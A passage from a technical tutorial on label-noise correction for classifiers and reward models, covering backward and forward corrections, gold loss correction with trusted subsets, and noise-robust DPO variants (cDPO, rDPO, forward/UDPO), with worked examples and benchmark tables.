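| | Loss if observed good | Loss if observed bad | Average loss, truly good output | Target if observed good | Target if observed bad |
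|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 | 1 | 0 |
| **Backward** | −0.233 | 3.148 | 0.105 | 1.154 | −0.385 |
| **Forward** | 0.180 | 1.802 | 0.342 | 0.970 | 0.545 |

T fixes the backward targets, which lie outside the range 0 to 1. The forward target also depends on the model's current prediction. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) derives it as the probability of the true label given that prediction and the observed label. When the model is 90 percent confident that an output is good, a "bad" label lowers the target only to 54.5 percent, because the label is quite likely to be a mistake.

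### Negative losses, variance and overfitting

The loss of −0.233 is harmless in an average over many outputs, but negative losses can lead a large network to overfit. As p approaches 1, L(bad) grows without limit, so the corrected loss for an observed "good" falls without limit. This corrected loss is −0.70 at p = 0.99 and −1.06 at p = 0.999. The same happens for an observed "bad" as p approaches 0. A network that can fit every training example separately can therefore keep lowering its loss by moving p closer to every observed label, including the wrong ones.

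Having many similar examples prevents this. If a classifier cannot tell some outputs apart and must give them all the same p, the loss is smallest when p equals the share labelled good, minus 0.25, divided by 0.65. If these outputs have a 90 percent chance of being good, about 83.5 percent of 1,000 labels will be "good", and p will be 0.90 ± 0.035. With only ten outputs, there is a 16 percent chance that all the labels are "good". The formula then gives 1.154, and the loss has no minimum. A large network can tell nearly all its training examples apart, so it can fit each label separately.

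The proof of unbiasedness treats the prediction as fixed while the label varies. Training breaks this condition because the model's predictions depend on the particular errors in its training labels. The corrected loss remains unbiased on held-out outputs. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018) studies a related problem, in which each label names a class that the example does not belong to. It recommends using the corrected loss on held-out data to choose settings or decide when to stop training, even if the model is trained with another loss.

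Even without overfitting, the correction increases variance. The difference between the two corrected losses is

B(bad) − B(good) = [L(bad) − L(good)] / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

For a truly good output at p = 0.9, the corrected losses for the two observed labels differ by 2.197/0.65 = 3.38, and the standard deviation is 1.01, almost ten times the average loss. If both error rates were 0.45, the divisor would be 0.10, so an observed "good" would have a loss of −9.8 and an observed "bad" a loss of 12.2. The average would still be 0.105, but the standard deviation would be 10.9, and the team would need about 116 times as many examples to estimate the average as precisely.

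Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound that includes both problems. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's clean loss exceeds that of the best model in its family by no more than

4KR + 2√(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of examples and R measures how well the family can fit random labels. K, the steepest slope of the corrected loss, is at most 2/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1) times the steepest slope of the original. This multiplier is 3.1 in the running example and 20 when the divisor is 0.10. For a network that can fit any set of labels, R stays large however much data the team has, so the bound offers little reassurance.

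Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, also study labels that name a wrong class. They find that unbiased losses give training steps that are right on average but usually far from the right direction on any one batch. Their alternative adds some bias but gives steadier steps and overfits less. Another way to reduce overfitting is to keep the estimated loss from going below zero. According to *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019), earlier work did this with a maximum operator or by reversing the training step. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* reports that its non-negative version reduced overfitting and performed better, although it was no longer unbiased.

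When T is hard to invert, Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing it with the identity matrix, which represents error-free labels. A weight of 0.2 on the identity reduces both error rates by a fifth. In the running example, they become 0.20 and 0.08, and the divisor rises from 0.65 to 0.72. The difference between the corrected losses falls only from 3.38 to 3.05, while the average loss for a truly good output rises from 0.105 to 0.166.

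Mixing has a larger effect when the divisor is small. With both rates at 0.45, the same weight raises the divisor from 0.10 to 0.28 and cuts the difference between the losses from 22.0 to 7.8, but it also brings back most of the original bias. The average loss for a truly good output becomes 0.81, compared with 1.09 without correction and 0.105 with clean labels. Mixing also doesn't stop the loss from falling without limit, because the corrected loss still subtracts a multiple of L(bad) or L(good) as long as the mixed matrix has a nonzero flip rate.

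### What constant noise leaves alone

Some uses of a classifier need no correction if the data are plentiful. For each output,

P(observed good) = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) P(truly good).

As long as ρ0 + ρ1 is below 1, the noisy probability rises with the true one. For example, true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 become noisy probabilities of 0.835 and 0.64. A classifier that learns the noisy probabilities perfectly will therefore rank outputs correctly, and a team that only wants the best of several outputs can use it without correction. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes the same point with the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that shows how many good and bad cases a classifier accepts at each threshold. The ideal noisy and clean classifiers have the same curve, and the only difficulty is choosing the threshold.

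In the running example, a noisy probability of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of (0.5 − 0.25)/0.65 = 0.385. An uncorrected classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 will therefore accept many outputs that are more likely bad than good. Raising the threshold to 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.575 fixes this. If ρ0 and ρ1 are equal, the threshold doesn't need to change.

Natarajan and colleagues offer a second method based on this shift. It multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.425 when the observed label is "good" and by 0.575 when it is "bad". They prove that a classifier's weighted error rate on noisy labels is a constant plus a fixed multiple of its true error rate. The classifier with the fewest weighted errors on noisy data therefore also makes the fewest errors on clean data. Both weights are positive, so the loss cannot fall below zero. However, the method corrects the classifier's decisions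 but not its probabilities, which matters if the team wants to use the probability as a reward.

With limited data, rankings also become less reliable, because label noise shrinks the difference between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 from 0.30 to 0.195. Distinguishing the two by repeated labeling takes about 2.6 times as many noisy labels as clean ones.

### How the two corrections have performed

Patrini and colleagues compared the corrections by adding errors to clean datasets. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they changed some trucks to automobiles, birds to airplanes and deer to horses, and swapped some cats and dogs. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they moved labels to the next class in a group of similar ones. In IMDB, a set of film reviews, they flipped 5 percent of the labels in one direction and 40 percent in the other. The table gives percent accuracy on clean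 test data. Its last column uses a T estimated from the noisy labels, without a trusted subset.

| Dataset and error rate in affected classes | No correction | Backward, true T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 89.0 | 84.4 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 63.5 | 53.8 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 15.9 |
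| IMDB, 5% and 40%, simple network | 58.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| IMDB, 5% and 40%, recurrent network | 71.4 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rows come from 32-layer and 44-layer networks, each trained only once. Forward correction usually did better, and backward correction was worse than no correction at the lower error rate. With two classes, as in pointwise reward labels, the two methods performed similarly. *CleanRM* found that backward correction did better than forward correction for reward models when each example had its own error rates.

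On CIFAR-10 at 60 percent noise, most labels are wrong in five of the ten classes, so a network that learns the most common label for each class gets about half the test images right. The uncorrected network scored 53.6 percent. Forward correction with the known T recovered nearly all the lost accuracy because T specifies that most images labelled "cat" are really dogs. Backward correction has to use large weights here. Its loss for an image labelled "cat" is 3 L(dog) − 2 L(cat).

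Patrini and colleagues suspected that such weights make optimisation harder, since both corrections have the same minimum with unlimited data. The curvature of the loss may also matter. They prove that backward correction leaves it unchanged in networks of piecewise-linear units, while forward correction can change it. Another explanation, given by An, Chen and colleagues (2018) in *Skeptical Deep Learning with Distribution Correction*, is that forward correction may partly compensate when the real error rates vary between examples, because it weights each possible true label by the model's prediction for that example.

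The main limitation was estimating the matrix T. Across the experiments, accuracy was typically about 10 points lower with an estimated matrix than with the true one. On CIFAR-100 at 60 percent noise, it was 52.5 points lower, and slightly lower than with no correction.

The gains were also much smaller on real errors, even though Patrini and colleagues had trusted labels. Clothing1M contains a million clothing images with noisy labels from the web and 50,000 more with labels that people have checked. The team estimated T from counts on images that had both kinds of label. Accuracy rose from 68.94 percent without correction to 69.13 with backward correction and 69.84 with forward. Training on the 50,000 clean images alone gave 75.19 percent. Their best result, 80.38 percent, came from fine-tuning the forward-corrected network on the clean images. They didn't fine-tune the uncorrected network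 the same way, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed.

Feng and colleagues later found that forward correction can fail even with the exact T. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its accuracy peaked early, then fell to that of an uncorrected network. Unlike the backward loss, the forward loss has a lower limit, but a network can reach it by memorising labels. In the running example, the loss is smallest at p = 1 for an observed "good" and at p = 0 for an observed "bad". A network that memorises every label therefore ends up with the same predictions as it would without correction.

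In *Label Noise*, Toner and Storkey (2023) measured how far the forward loss can fall below a reasonable value. With two classes and 40 percent of labels flipped, a model that knows the true labels but not which ones are flipped has an average forward loss of 0.673, while a model that memorises the noisy labels can reach 0.511. They therefore reverse the training step whenever the loss on a batch falls below a bound calculated from the noise rate. On CIFAR-10 with 40 percent noise, this raised the accuracy of forward correction from 75.1 to 82.2 percent.

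The same reasoning gives a bound of 0.42 for the running example, whereas memorising every label would bring the average loss down to 0.17. These calculations assume that each output is clearly good or clearly bad. When the true label is uncertain, as it often is for helpfulness, the correct bound is higher, so the calculated one will allow some overfitting.

Pretraining and data augmentation also help. Feng and colleagues combined forward correction with a pretrained image encoder and Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels. On CIFAR-10 with 80 percent noise, a simple classifier on top of the frozen encoder reached 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 63.3 percent for forward correction alone. On Clothing1M, the frozen version reached only 61.85 percent, and training the encoder as well raised this to 72.24 percent. In a separate test on frozen features, adding the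 correction raised accuracy most at high noise rates and brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

A more recent comparison suggests that training for too long can reduce accuracy more than an imperfect T does. In *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested forward correction on CIFAR-10 with 80 percent noise. With the exact matrix and 200 passes through the data, accuracy was 68.4 percent. Using an estimated matrix lowered it to 66.7 percent, while stopping early with the exact matrix raised it to 72.0 percent. Adding Mixup gave 73.7 percent. Their own method reached 75.4 percent by also raising the score of the most probable true class when it differed from the observed label. They chose the stopping point using 1,000 clean images at a different noise level. A team correcting reward labels could choose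 its stopping point with the held-out part of its trusted subset, as long as it keeps some of those examples for the final evaluation.

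## Gold loss correction from start to finish

Gold loss correction uses a trusted subset to estimate the transition matrix T that forward correction needs, then trains with T. Hendrycks and colleagues designed it for trusted examples that have no observed labels, so a classifier predicts what those labels would have been.

### The three steps

The team first trains a classifier on the untrusted data with the observed labels uncorrected, so that it learns to predict the labels the noisy labelling process would produce. If the trusted examples came from the large dataset, the team leaves them out of this training because the classifier could memorise their observed labels.

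Next, the team runs the classifier on the trusted examples and averages its predictions separately for each true class. Suppose three trusted outputs are truly good, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.89 of being labeled "good". The average is 0.90, so the row of T for truly good outputs is 0.10 for "bad" and 0.90 for "good". If two truly bad outputs get probabilities of 0.22 and 0.28, their average is 0.25, so the row for truly bad outputs is 0.75 for "bad" and 0.25 for "good". The flip rates are therefore ρ1 = 0.10 and ρ0 = 0.25, as in the running example.

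The team then trains a new model on both sets of data, using the forward loss with the estimated T for untrusted examples and ordinary cross-entropy loss for trusted examples, since their labels are correct. Hendrycks and colleagues say that training directly on trusted labels helps when error rates vary somewhat between examples, but they attribute most of the gain to the matrix.

*A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data* (Hou, Qin and colleagues, 2020) avoids training a second model by applying the inverse of the matrix to the predictions of the classifier trained on noisy labels. This takes little computation but can produce impossible probabilities. In the running example, a prediction of 0.95 becomes (0.95 − 0.25)/0.65 = 1.08.

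### Why averaging predictions gives the matrix

The error rate for a true class is the average of the error rates of the inputs in that class. If the trusted subset contains n_i examples of class i, then

T_ij ≈ (1/n_i) Σ P(observed j | true i, x),

where the sum runs over those examples. The classifier cannot supply the probabilities in this sum, because it sees only the input x and not the true label. Gold loss correction uses the classifier's predictions instead:

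T̂_ij = (1/n_i) Σ P̂(observed j | x).

The two sums agree if the observed and true labels are independent given the input, that is, if P(observed j | true i, x) = P(observed j | x).

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, the people or programs that produce noisy labels usually see only the input. Second, the condition holds whenever each input has only one possible true label. Hou and colleagues prove that in this second case, with unlimited data and constant error rates, the classifier's prediction for any input is exactly the row of T for its true class, so one trusted example per class would be enough to estimate T.

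Gold loss correction requires the noisy label to be independent of the true label given the input. This condition is easy to confuse with instance-independent noise, which means that the noisy label is independent of the input given the true label. When inputs are ambiguous, data can satisfy one condition and violate the other.

### Counting and Patrini's estimator

If the verified examples still have their observed labels, the team can fill the matrix by counting. Counting requires neither a classifier nor the independence condition, but it is subject to sampling error. With 40 truly bad outputs and ρ0 = 0.25, the margin of error on a counted rate is about 0.13. Gold loss correction averages 40 predictions instead of 40 labels, and if every prediction is close to 0.25, the average hardly varies. However, verifying more examples won't remove errors in the classifier.

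Counting is the better choice for most reward and preference data, which have only one or two rates to estimate. Gold loss correction is useful when the trusted examples come from elsewhere and never had observed labels, or when there are many classes. CIFAR-100, for example, has 9,900 possible kinds of error, but a trusted subset of 5 percent contains only 25 images per class, too few to estimate each error rate well by counting.

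*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) reverses the roles of the clean and noisy data. It trains a model on a subset that an algorithm selected as clean, then treats the model's predictions on the noisy data as the true labels.

Patrini and colleagues use no trusted labels. Their estimator assumes that each class has at least one input that certainly belongs to it. Only noise can make the observed label of such an input uncertain, so the classifier's prediction for that input equals a row of T. To find these inputs, they take the one with the highest predicted probability for each label. In the running example, the noisy probability of "good" can only range from 0.25 for a certainly bad output to 0.90 for a certainly good one, so the highest prediction gives 1 − ρ1 and the lowest gives ρ0.

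If no output is certain to be good or bad, the estimated error rates are too high. Suppose the clearest good output has a 90 percent chance of being good and the clearest bad one has a 10 percent chance. Their noisy probabilities are 0.835 and 0.315, so the estimates are ρ1 = 0.165 and ρ0 = 0.315. The divisor 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 is then 0.52 instead of 0.65.

The estimator also depends on the classifier being accurate at one extreme point. In practice, Patrini and colleagues take the 97th percentile of the predictions instead of the maximum, except on CIFAR-100, where the percentile worked very poorly. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the estimator's error. One part of the bound comes from the lack of examples whose class is certain, and more data does not shrink it.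 Another part comes from errors in the predicted probabilities and can shrink very slowly when inputs have many features. By the paper's formula, with ten features and probabilities that change fairly smoothly, halving this second part can take 4,096 times as much data.

In tests on images of digits and a dataset of letters, the estimator's error stopped falling as the data grew. The proposed replacement selects a group of inputs in which one observed label is as common as possible, then counts the observed labels in that group. Its error continued to fall and, like the original estimator, it used no trusted labels.

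Some preference pairs have a certain winner, for example when one response is gibberish. Raters probably make fewer mistakes on these pairs, just as GPT-4 agreed with people almost every time when one model was much better than the other. A flip rate estimated from the clearest pairs would then be too low for the rest, so a team with a trusted subset has little reason to estimate it that way.

### Why ambiguous preferences break the estimate

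Suppose that for every pair, there is a 70 percent chance that the rater truly prefers response A, and that slips reverse 10 percent of the labels. The true label here is the rater's own considered choice, which the text of the two responses doesn't determine. A perfect classifier predicts the label "A" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for every pair. Its average prediction is therefore 0.66 whether the trusted pairs are ones where A is truly better or ones where B is:

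| | Observed: A | Observed: B |
|---|---|---|
| **True: A** | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| **True: B** | 0.66 | 0.34 |

This matrix has no inverse, so backward correction is impossible. Forward correction also fails because the matrix turns any probability the model gives to A into 0.66, so the loss never changes and the model learns nothing from the untrusted pairs.

Among 1,000 verified pairs, A is the true winner in about 700, and 70 of those are labeled "B". B is the true winner in the other 300, and 30 of those are labeled "A". Counting therefore gives the correct error rate for each true winner, 0.10 in both cases.

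Shuffling the two responses makes the matrix invertible but doesn't remove the bias. Let D be the chance that two independent draws of the true preference for the same pair differ. The classifier predicts a fresh label for each pair, not the label that came from the verified preference. A fresh label disagrees with the verified one if the new draw differs and escapes flipping, or if it matches and gets flipped. The estimated flip rate is therefore

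ε̂ = D(1 − ε) + (1 − D)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)D.

| Pairs in the dataset | D | Estimate if no label is wrong | Estimate if 10% are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have a certain winner | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Half certain, half split 70–30 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| All split 70–30 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

If every pair is split 70–30, an error-free dataset appears to have 42 percent of its labels wrong. For the mixed dataset with a real flip rate of 0.10, the estimated factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is 2.2 instead of 1.25. A model trained with this estimate would give the more popular response in a contested pair a probability of 84 percent instead of 70. Patrini's estimator would recover the correct flip rate for the mixed dataset if slips are equally common on clear and contested pairs.

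The same bias can arise when people would all agree on the winner but the classifier can't identify it. For example, a small model may score two long mathematical answers equally even though one contains a mistake that both the rater and the verifier notice. The observed and true labels then both reflect information that the classifier lacks. Defining the true label as a majority verdict helps only if the classifier can predict that verdict from the text. If a few hundred verified pairs have kept their observed labels, the team can count the flip rate on those pairs and compare it with the classifier's estimate. A large gap means that the classifier is inaccurate or that the condition fails.

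### The 2018 experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method by corrupting clean datasets. They usually set aside 5, 10 or 25 percent of the training data as trusted and added label errors to the rest. Uniform noise replaced a label with a random class, while flip noise moved labels from each class to one other class. On CIFAR-100 they also confused classes only with similar ones, such as beds with couches. They measured test error at 11 noise strengths from 0 to 1 and reported the area under the curve, which is roughly the average percentage error.

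The trusted examples had no observed labels, so flips couldn't be counted directly. The closest alternative to averaging the classifier's probabilities was a confusion matrix, which counts its most probable label for each trusted example. That discards most of the information about the noise. In the running example, a perfect classifier gives truly good outputs a 90 percent chance of the label "good" and truly bad ones a 25 percent chance. The most probable label is always correct, so the confusion matrix shows no errors.

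The table gives the mean areas over all noise types and trusted fractions. Lower areas are better. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, SST contains sentences from film reviews, and the Twitter task is to label the part of speech of each word. Forward correction uses Patrini's estimator.

| Dataset | Classes | Trusted data only | No correction | Forward correction | Confusion matrix | Gold loss correction |
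|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 19.0 | 30.6 | 31.8 | 11.5 | 5.0 |
| SVHN | 10 | 61.5 | 38.2 | 33.9 | 16.1 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 29.4 | 42.6 | 23.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 67.3 | 53.7 | 51.9 | 37.5 | 30.2 |
| Twitter | 25 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 24.6 | 18.4 |
| IMDB | 2 | 28.5 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 22.5 | 22.0 |
| SST | 2 | 35.6 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 24.4 | 23.3 |

Most of the advantage over forward correction comes from the better matrix. When the researchers kept Patrini's estimate but added the ordinary loss on trusted examples, the area on CIFAR-10 rose from 23.0 to 37.3. On CIFAR-100 with flip noise and 5 percent trusted data, replacing their own estimate with the exact matrix improved the result by only 0.96 points. The confusion matrix did slightly better only on SVHN, where the trusted fractions were just 0.1, 1 and 5 percent.

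The two-class results matter most for preferences, and there the gain over a confusion matrix was only 0.5 points on IMDB and 1.1 on SST. The large gains over no correction are somewhat misleading, because with two classes, flip noise at strengths above 0.5 reverses most of the labels and an uncorrected model learns the opposite of the truth. Few preference datasets are likely to have that much noise.

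Uniform noise is a fairer comparison because, with two classes, it never makes more than about half of the labels wrong. Gold loss correction lowered the average area across the three trusted fractions from 24.6 to 22.0 on IMDB and from 27.1 to 23.1 on SST. Modest gains make sense because equal error rates in both classes leave the ideal decision threshold at 0.5.

Adding random errors to true labels violates the independence condition unless each input has a single true label, which is nearly the case for photographs of trucks and cats. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore ran another test that meets the condition exactly. They sampled labels from the predictions of a partly trained network whose only input was the images. On CIFAR-10, 40 percent of these labels were correct. Gold loss correction reduced test error from 28.3 to 26.9 percent with 1 percent trusted data, and from 25.9 to 19.2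 percent with 10 percent trusted data.

At that larger size, a competing method called distillation did slightly better, with an error of 17.8 percent. Distillation trains a network on the trusted data alone and mixes its predictions into the noisy labels. With 1 percent trusted data, its error was 60.4 percent, because that was too little data to train a useful network, which takes far more examples than estimating a matrix.

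Gold loss correction reached 80.67 percent accuracy on Clothing1M, which has real label errors, using all 50,000 trusted training labels. Forward correction reached 79.03 percent under the same training procedure. Patrini and colleagues had already reached 80.38 percent using a matrix of counted flip rates and fine-tuning on the trusted images, but they used a different network.

### Later results on reward data

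In October 2026, *CleanRM* compared gold loss correction with more than 20 other approaches on pointwise reward labels. The researchers converted ratings from three datasets into good and bad labels, kept 5 percent of the training data clean, and flipped labels in the rest. They scored each reward model by R² on clean test data, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

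| Method | Uses clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction | No | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| Gold loss correction | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Gold loss correction beat uncorrected training and ordinary forward correction on all three datasets. But eight of the 12 denoising methods that used no clean labels beat it on every dataset. The best was SelectiveRM, by Pan and colleagues, which compares each label with the model's predictions for similar outputs and leaves out a fixed share of the data where the two match least.

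The benchmark was hard for any method with a single matrix because its designers made the chance of a flip depend on the score that another reward model gave each output. CleanRM was built to handle this kind of noise. A version of CleanRM restricted to one flip rate for all examples scored 0.100, 0.423 and 0.689, close to gold loss correction. This suggests that sharing rates across examples hurt gold loss correction more than its method of estimating them. The ranking might differ on data where the rates are constant.

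Methods that try to identify the wrong labels have also done well against matrix methods on images. For Clothing1M, Feng and colleagues list an accuracy of 74.8 percent for DivideMix, which separates examples that look clean from those that look mislabelled. They list 69.8 percent for forward correction, and 71.0 and 71.5 percent for T-Revision and Dual T, two newer ways of estimating T from noisy labels.

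Feng and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 to compare forward correction given the exact matrix with selection given a perfect list of the clean examples. As they increased the number of noisy labels per image from one to ten, the accuracy of forward correction approached that of perfect selection. The corrected model's confidence was also a much better guide to its accuracy, which matters to a team that wants to use the predicted probability as a reward.

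## Preference losses with a known flip rate

For preference pairs, the transition matrix has only one unknown, the flip rate ε, so the corrections become simple. Let L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) be the usual loss, where the margin Δ is the score of the response labelled as chosen minus the score of the other response. If the label is wrong, the loss should have been L(−Δ). These two losses always differ by the margin itself:

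L(−Δ) − L(Δ) = Δ.

Three main losses use a known flip rate. They work for both DPO and reward models.

### Conservative DPO, robust DPO and the forward loss

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε and averages the two possible losses:

(1 − ε) L(Δ) + ε L(−Δ) = L(Δ) + εΔ.

This is a form of label smoothing, a common way to keep classifiers from becoming overconfident. The extra term εΔ penalises large margins.

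Robust DPO (rDPO), by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, is the backward correction with both error rates equal to ε:

[(1 − ε) L(Δ) − ε L(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(Δ) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.20, the weights on L(Δ) and L(−Δ) are 0.8/0.6 = 1.333 and −0.2/0.6 = −0.333, and the loss simplifies to L(Δ) − 0.333Δ. The extra term lowers the loss as the margin Δ grows, whereas in cDPO it raises the loss.

Like any backward correction, rDPO is unbiased: its average over correct and flipped labels equals the clean loss.

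The forward correction passes the model's probability through the noise before taking the logarithm:

−log[(1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε σ(−Δ)].

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues presented two losses that reduce to this one, called UDPO for policies and URM for reward models. They worked out how noise changes the best margin, solved for the true margin and substituted it into the ordinary loss. With a = ε/(1 − ε), the result is

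−log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)].

To see that this is the forward loss, write σ(Δ) as e^Δ/(e^Δ + 1) and σ(−Δ) as 1/(e^Δ + 1). Then

(1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε σ(−Δ) = [(1 − ε) e^Δ + ε] / (e^Δ + 1)

= (1 − ε) (e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1).

Since 1 − ε = 1/(1 + a), taking the negative logarithm gives

forward loss = UDPO loss + log(1 + a).

The constant is 0.223 for ε = 0.20 and has no effect on training. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had already written down the forward loss in 2024 and derived cDPO from it as an upper bound. They rejected both because neither equals the clean loss when averaged over the random label flips. This objection is weaker than it sounds for the forward loss, which still has its minimum where the clean loss does.

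cDPO and rDPO can be easy to confuse in software. In an older version of TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, the `label_smoothing` setting supplies the flip rate to both, according to the *TRL documentation*. PyTorch's cDPO code uses the same name. In that version of TRL, a team that entered its measured flip rate without also choosing the "robust" loss would have trained with cDPO. The current documentation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, still lists rDPO as "robust" and gives the allowed range of rates as 0 up to, but not including, 0.5.

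### The margins each loss produces

Suppose that in a large group of similar pairs, the better response truly wins 90 percent of the time. A flip rate of 0.20 lowers the observed share to 74 percent. With enough data, the losses lead to these results:

| Loss | Learned probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.740 | 1.05 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.20 | 0.644 | 0.59 |
| rDPO or forward, ε = 0.20 | 0.900 | 2.20 |

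Conservative DPO (cDPO) lands further from the true preference probability than no correction does, because it smooths labels that the noise has already mixed. This lowers the target from 0.74 to 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644. The better response still has the higher probability, so cDPO is a reasonable guard against overconfidence, but it doesn't correct for the noise.

A correction also helps a reward model fit its data consistently. Suppose response A beats B 90 percent of the time, and B beats C 90 percent of the time. The true score gaps are 2.20 each, so the gap between A and C is 4.39, and A should beat C 98.8 percent of the time. If 20 percent of the labels are flipped at random, these rates fall to 74, 74 and 79 percent, which correspond to gaps of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. No set of scores can have these gaps, because the first two add up to 2.10, not 1.34. Without a correction, the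 model therefore can't fit all three comparisons exactly. With rDPO or the forward loss, the true scores fit all of them.

### How a single pair affects training

A large model can tell most of its training pairs apart, so each loss's effect on a single pair matters as well as its average effect. The table shows how strongly a pair pushes its own margin upwards when ε = 0.20, measured as the slope of the loss with the sign reversed. A negative margin means that the model disagrees with the label.

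| Margin Δ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the cDPO push is always the DPO push minus ε, and that the rDPO push is the DPO push plus ε/(1 − 2ε). For cDPO the push reaches zero at

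Δ = log[(1 − ε)/ε],

which is 1.39 here, and reverses beyond that point. The policy can still change a great deal before it gets there. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.39 means that the chosen response has become about a million times more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model.

With rDPO, the push never falls below 0.333, no matter how large the margin is. The loss on a single pair has no lower bound, because as Δ grows, L(Δ) approaches zero while −0.333Δ keeps falling. A large model can therefore overfit by widening every margin in the direction of the observed label, as with any backward correction.

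The forward loss stays between 0.223 and 1.609, and its push fades at both ends. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the push is largest at Δ = ½ log a = −0.69, where it equals (1 − √a)/(1 + √a) = 0.333. It is also the difference between two probabilities:

e^Δ/(e^Δ + a) − σ(Δ).

The left-hand term is the probability that the observed label is correct, given the model's current scores and the flip rate. At Δ = −4, a flip is a much more likely explanation than a surprising true preference, so this probability is only 7 percent and the pair has almost no effect.

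This protection slows learning when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the model ranks a pair incorrectly by a margin of 4, and the true winner is certain. Averaged over correct and flipped labels, the gradient towards the correct ranking is 0.98 with rDPO and 0.04 with the forward loss. DPO normally starts from the reference model, so every margin begins at zero, where the forward loss works well. A reward model that starts with confidently wrong scores could be harder to correct with the forward loss.

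When the model is already right by a margin of 2, the average push is 0.12 with rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels, and 0.02 with the forward loss. With uncorrected DPO it is −0.08, which pulls the margin back towards 1.39, and with cDPO it is −0.20. The rDPO average matches the clean-label value exactly, but the individual pushes are large and in opposite directions, at 0.45 for a correct label and −1.21 for a flipped one.

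Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that the rDPO loss without the division by 1 − 2ε has variance ε(1 − ε)Δ², and note that this stays bounded if the margins do. Dropping the divisor doesn't make the data more informative, because it also shrinks the useful signal. With the divisor, the standard deviation at Δ = 2 and ε = 0.20 is 1.33, while the clean loss is 0.13.

### How many more labels noise requires

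Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far the expected reward of an rDPO policy can fall below that of the best policy. Up to constants, the gap is at most

[√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε))] × √(d/n).

Here n is the number of pairs, d the number of parameters and β the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The factor γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid σ over the margins the policies can produce. The factor κ measures how well the starting policy covers the kinds of output the trained policy might produce.

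To keep the gap fixed, the number of pairs n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. At ε = 0.20 that is 1/0.36, or about 2.8 times as many pairs as with clean labels. The multiple is 1.6 at a flip rate of 0.10, 6.25 at 0.30 and 25 at 0.40. By this measure, buying labels with 20 percent flips saves money only if each costs less than 36 percent as much as a clean one.

The proof assumes that true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that every pair has the same known flip rate, below one half. It also assumes a log-linear policy, which roughly means that training changes only the last layer of the network, on top of fixed features. The parameters and rewards must be bounded, and the sampled pairs must vary in every direction of the feature space. For a full neural network, the bound on the parameter error has an extra term that more data does not remove.

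The bound is also loose. If margins can reach 5, γ is 0.0066, and the formula gives a dataset size over a thousand times larger than if all margins were near zero. The bound is therefore more useful for judging how the harm from noise grows than for choosing a dataset size.

Even the multiple of 2.8 is too low for some pairs. Estimating a pair's true split from repeated noisy labels takes 2.8 times as many labels as estimating it from clean ones if the split is 50–50, but 5.9 times as many if it is 90–10. Clean labels on a 90–10 pair vary little, so the flips add proportionally more uncertainty.

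### Experiments with added flips

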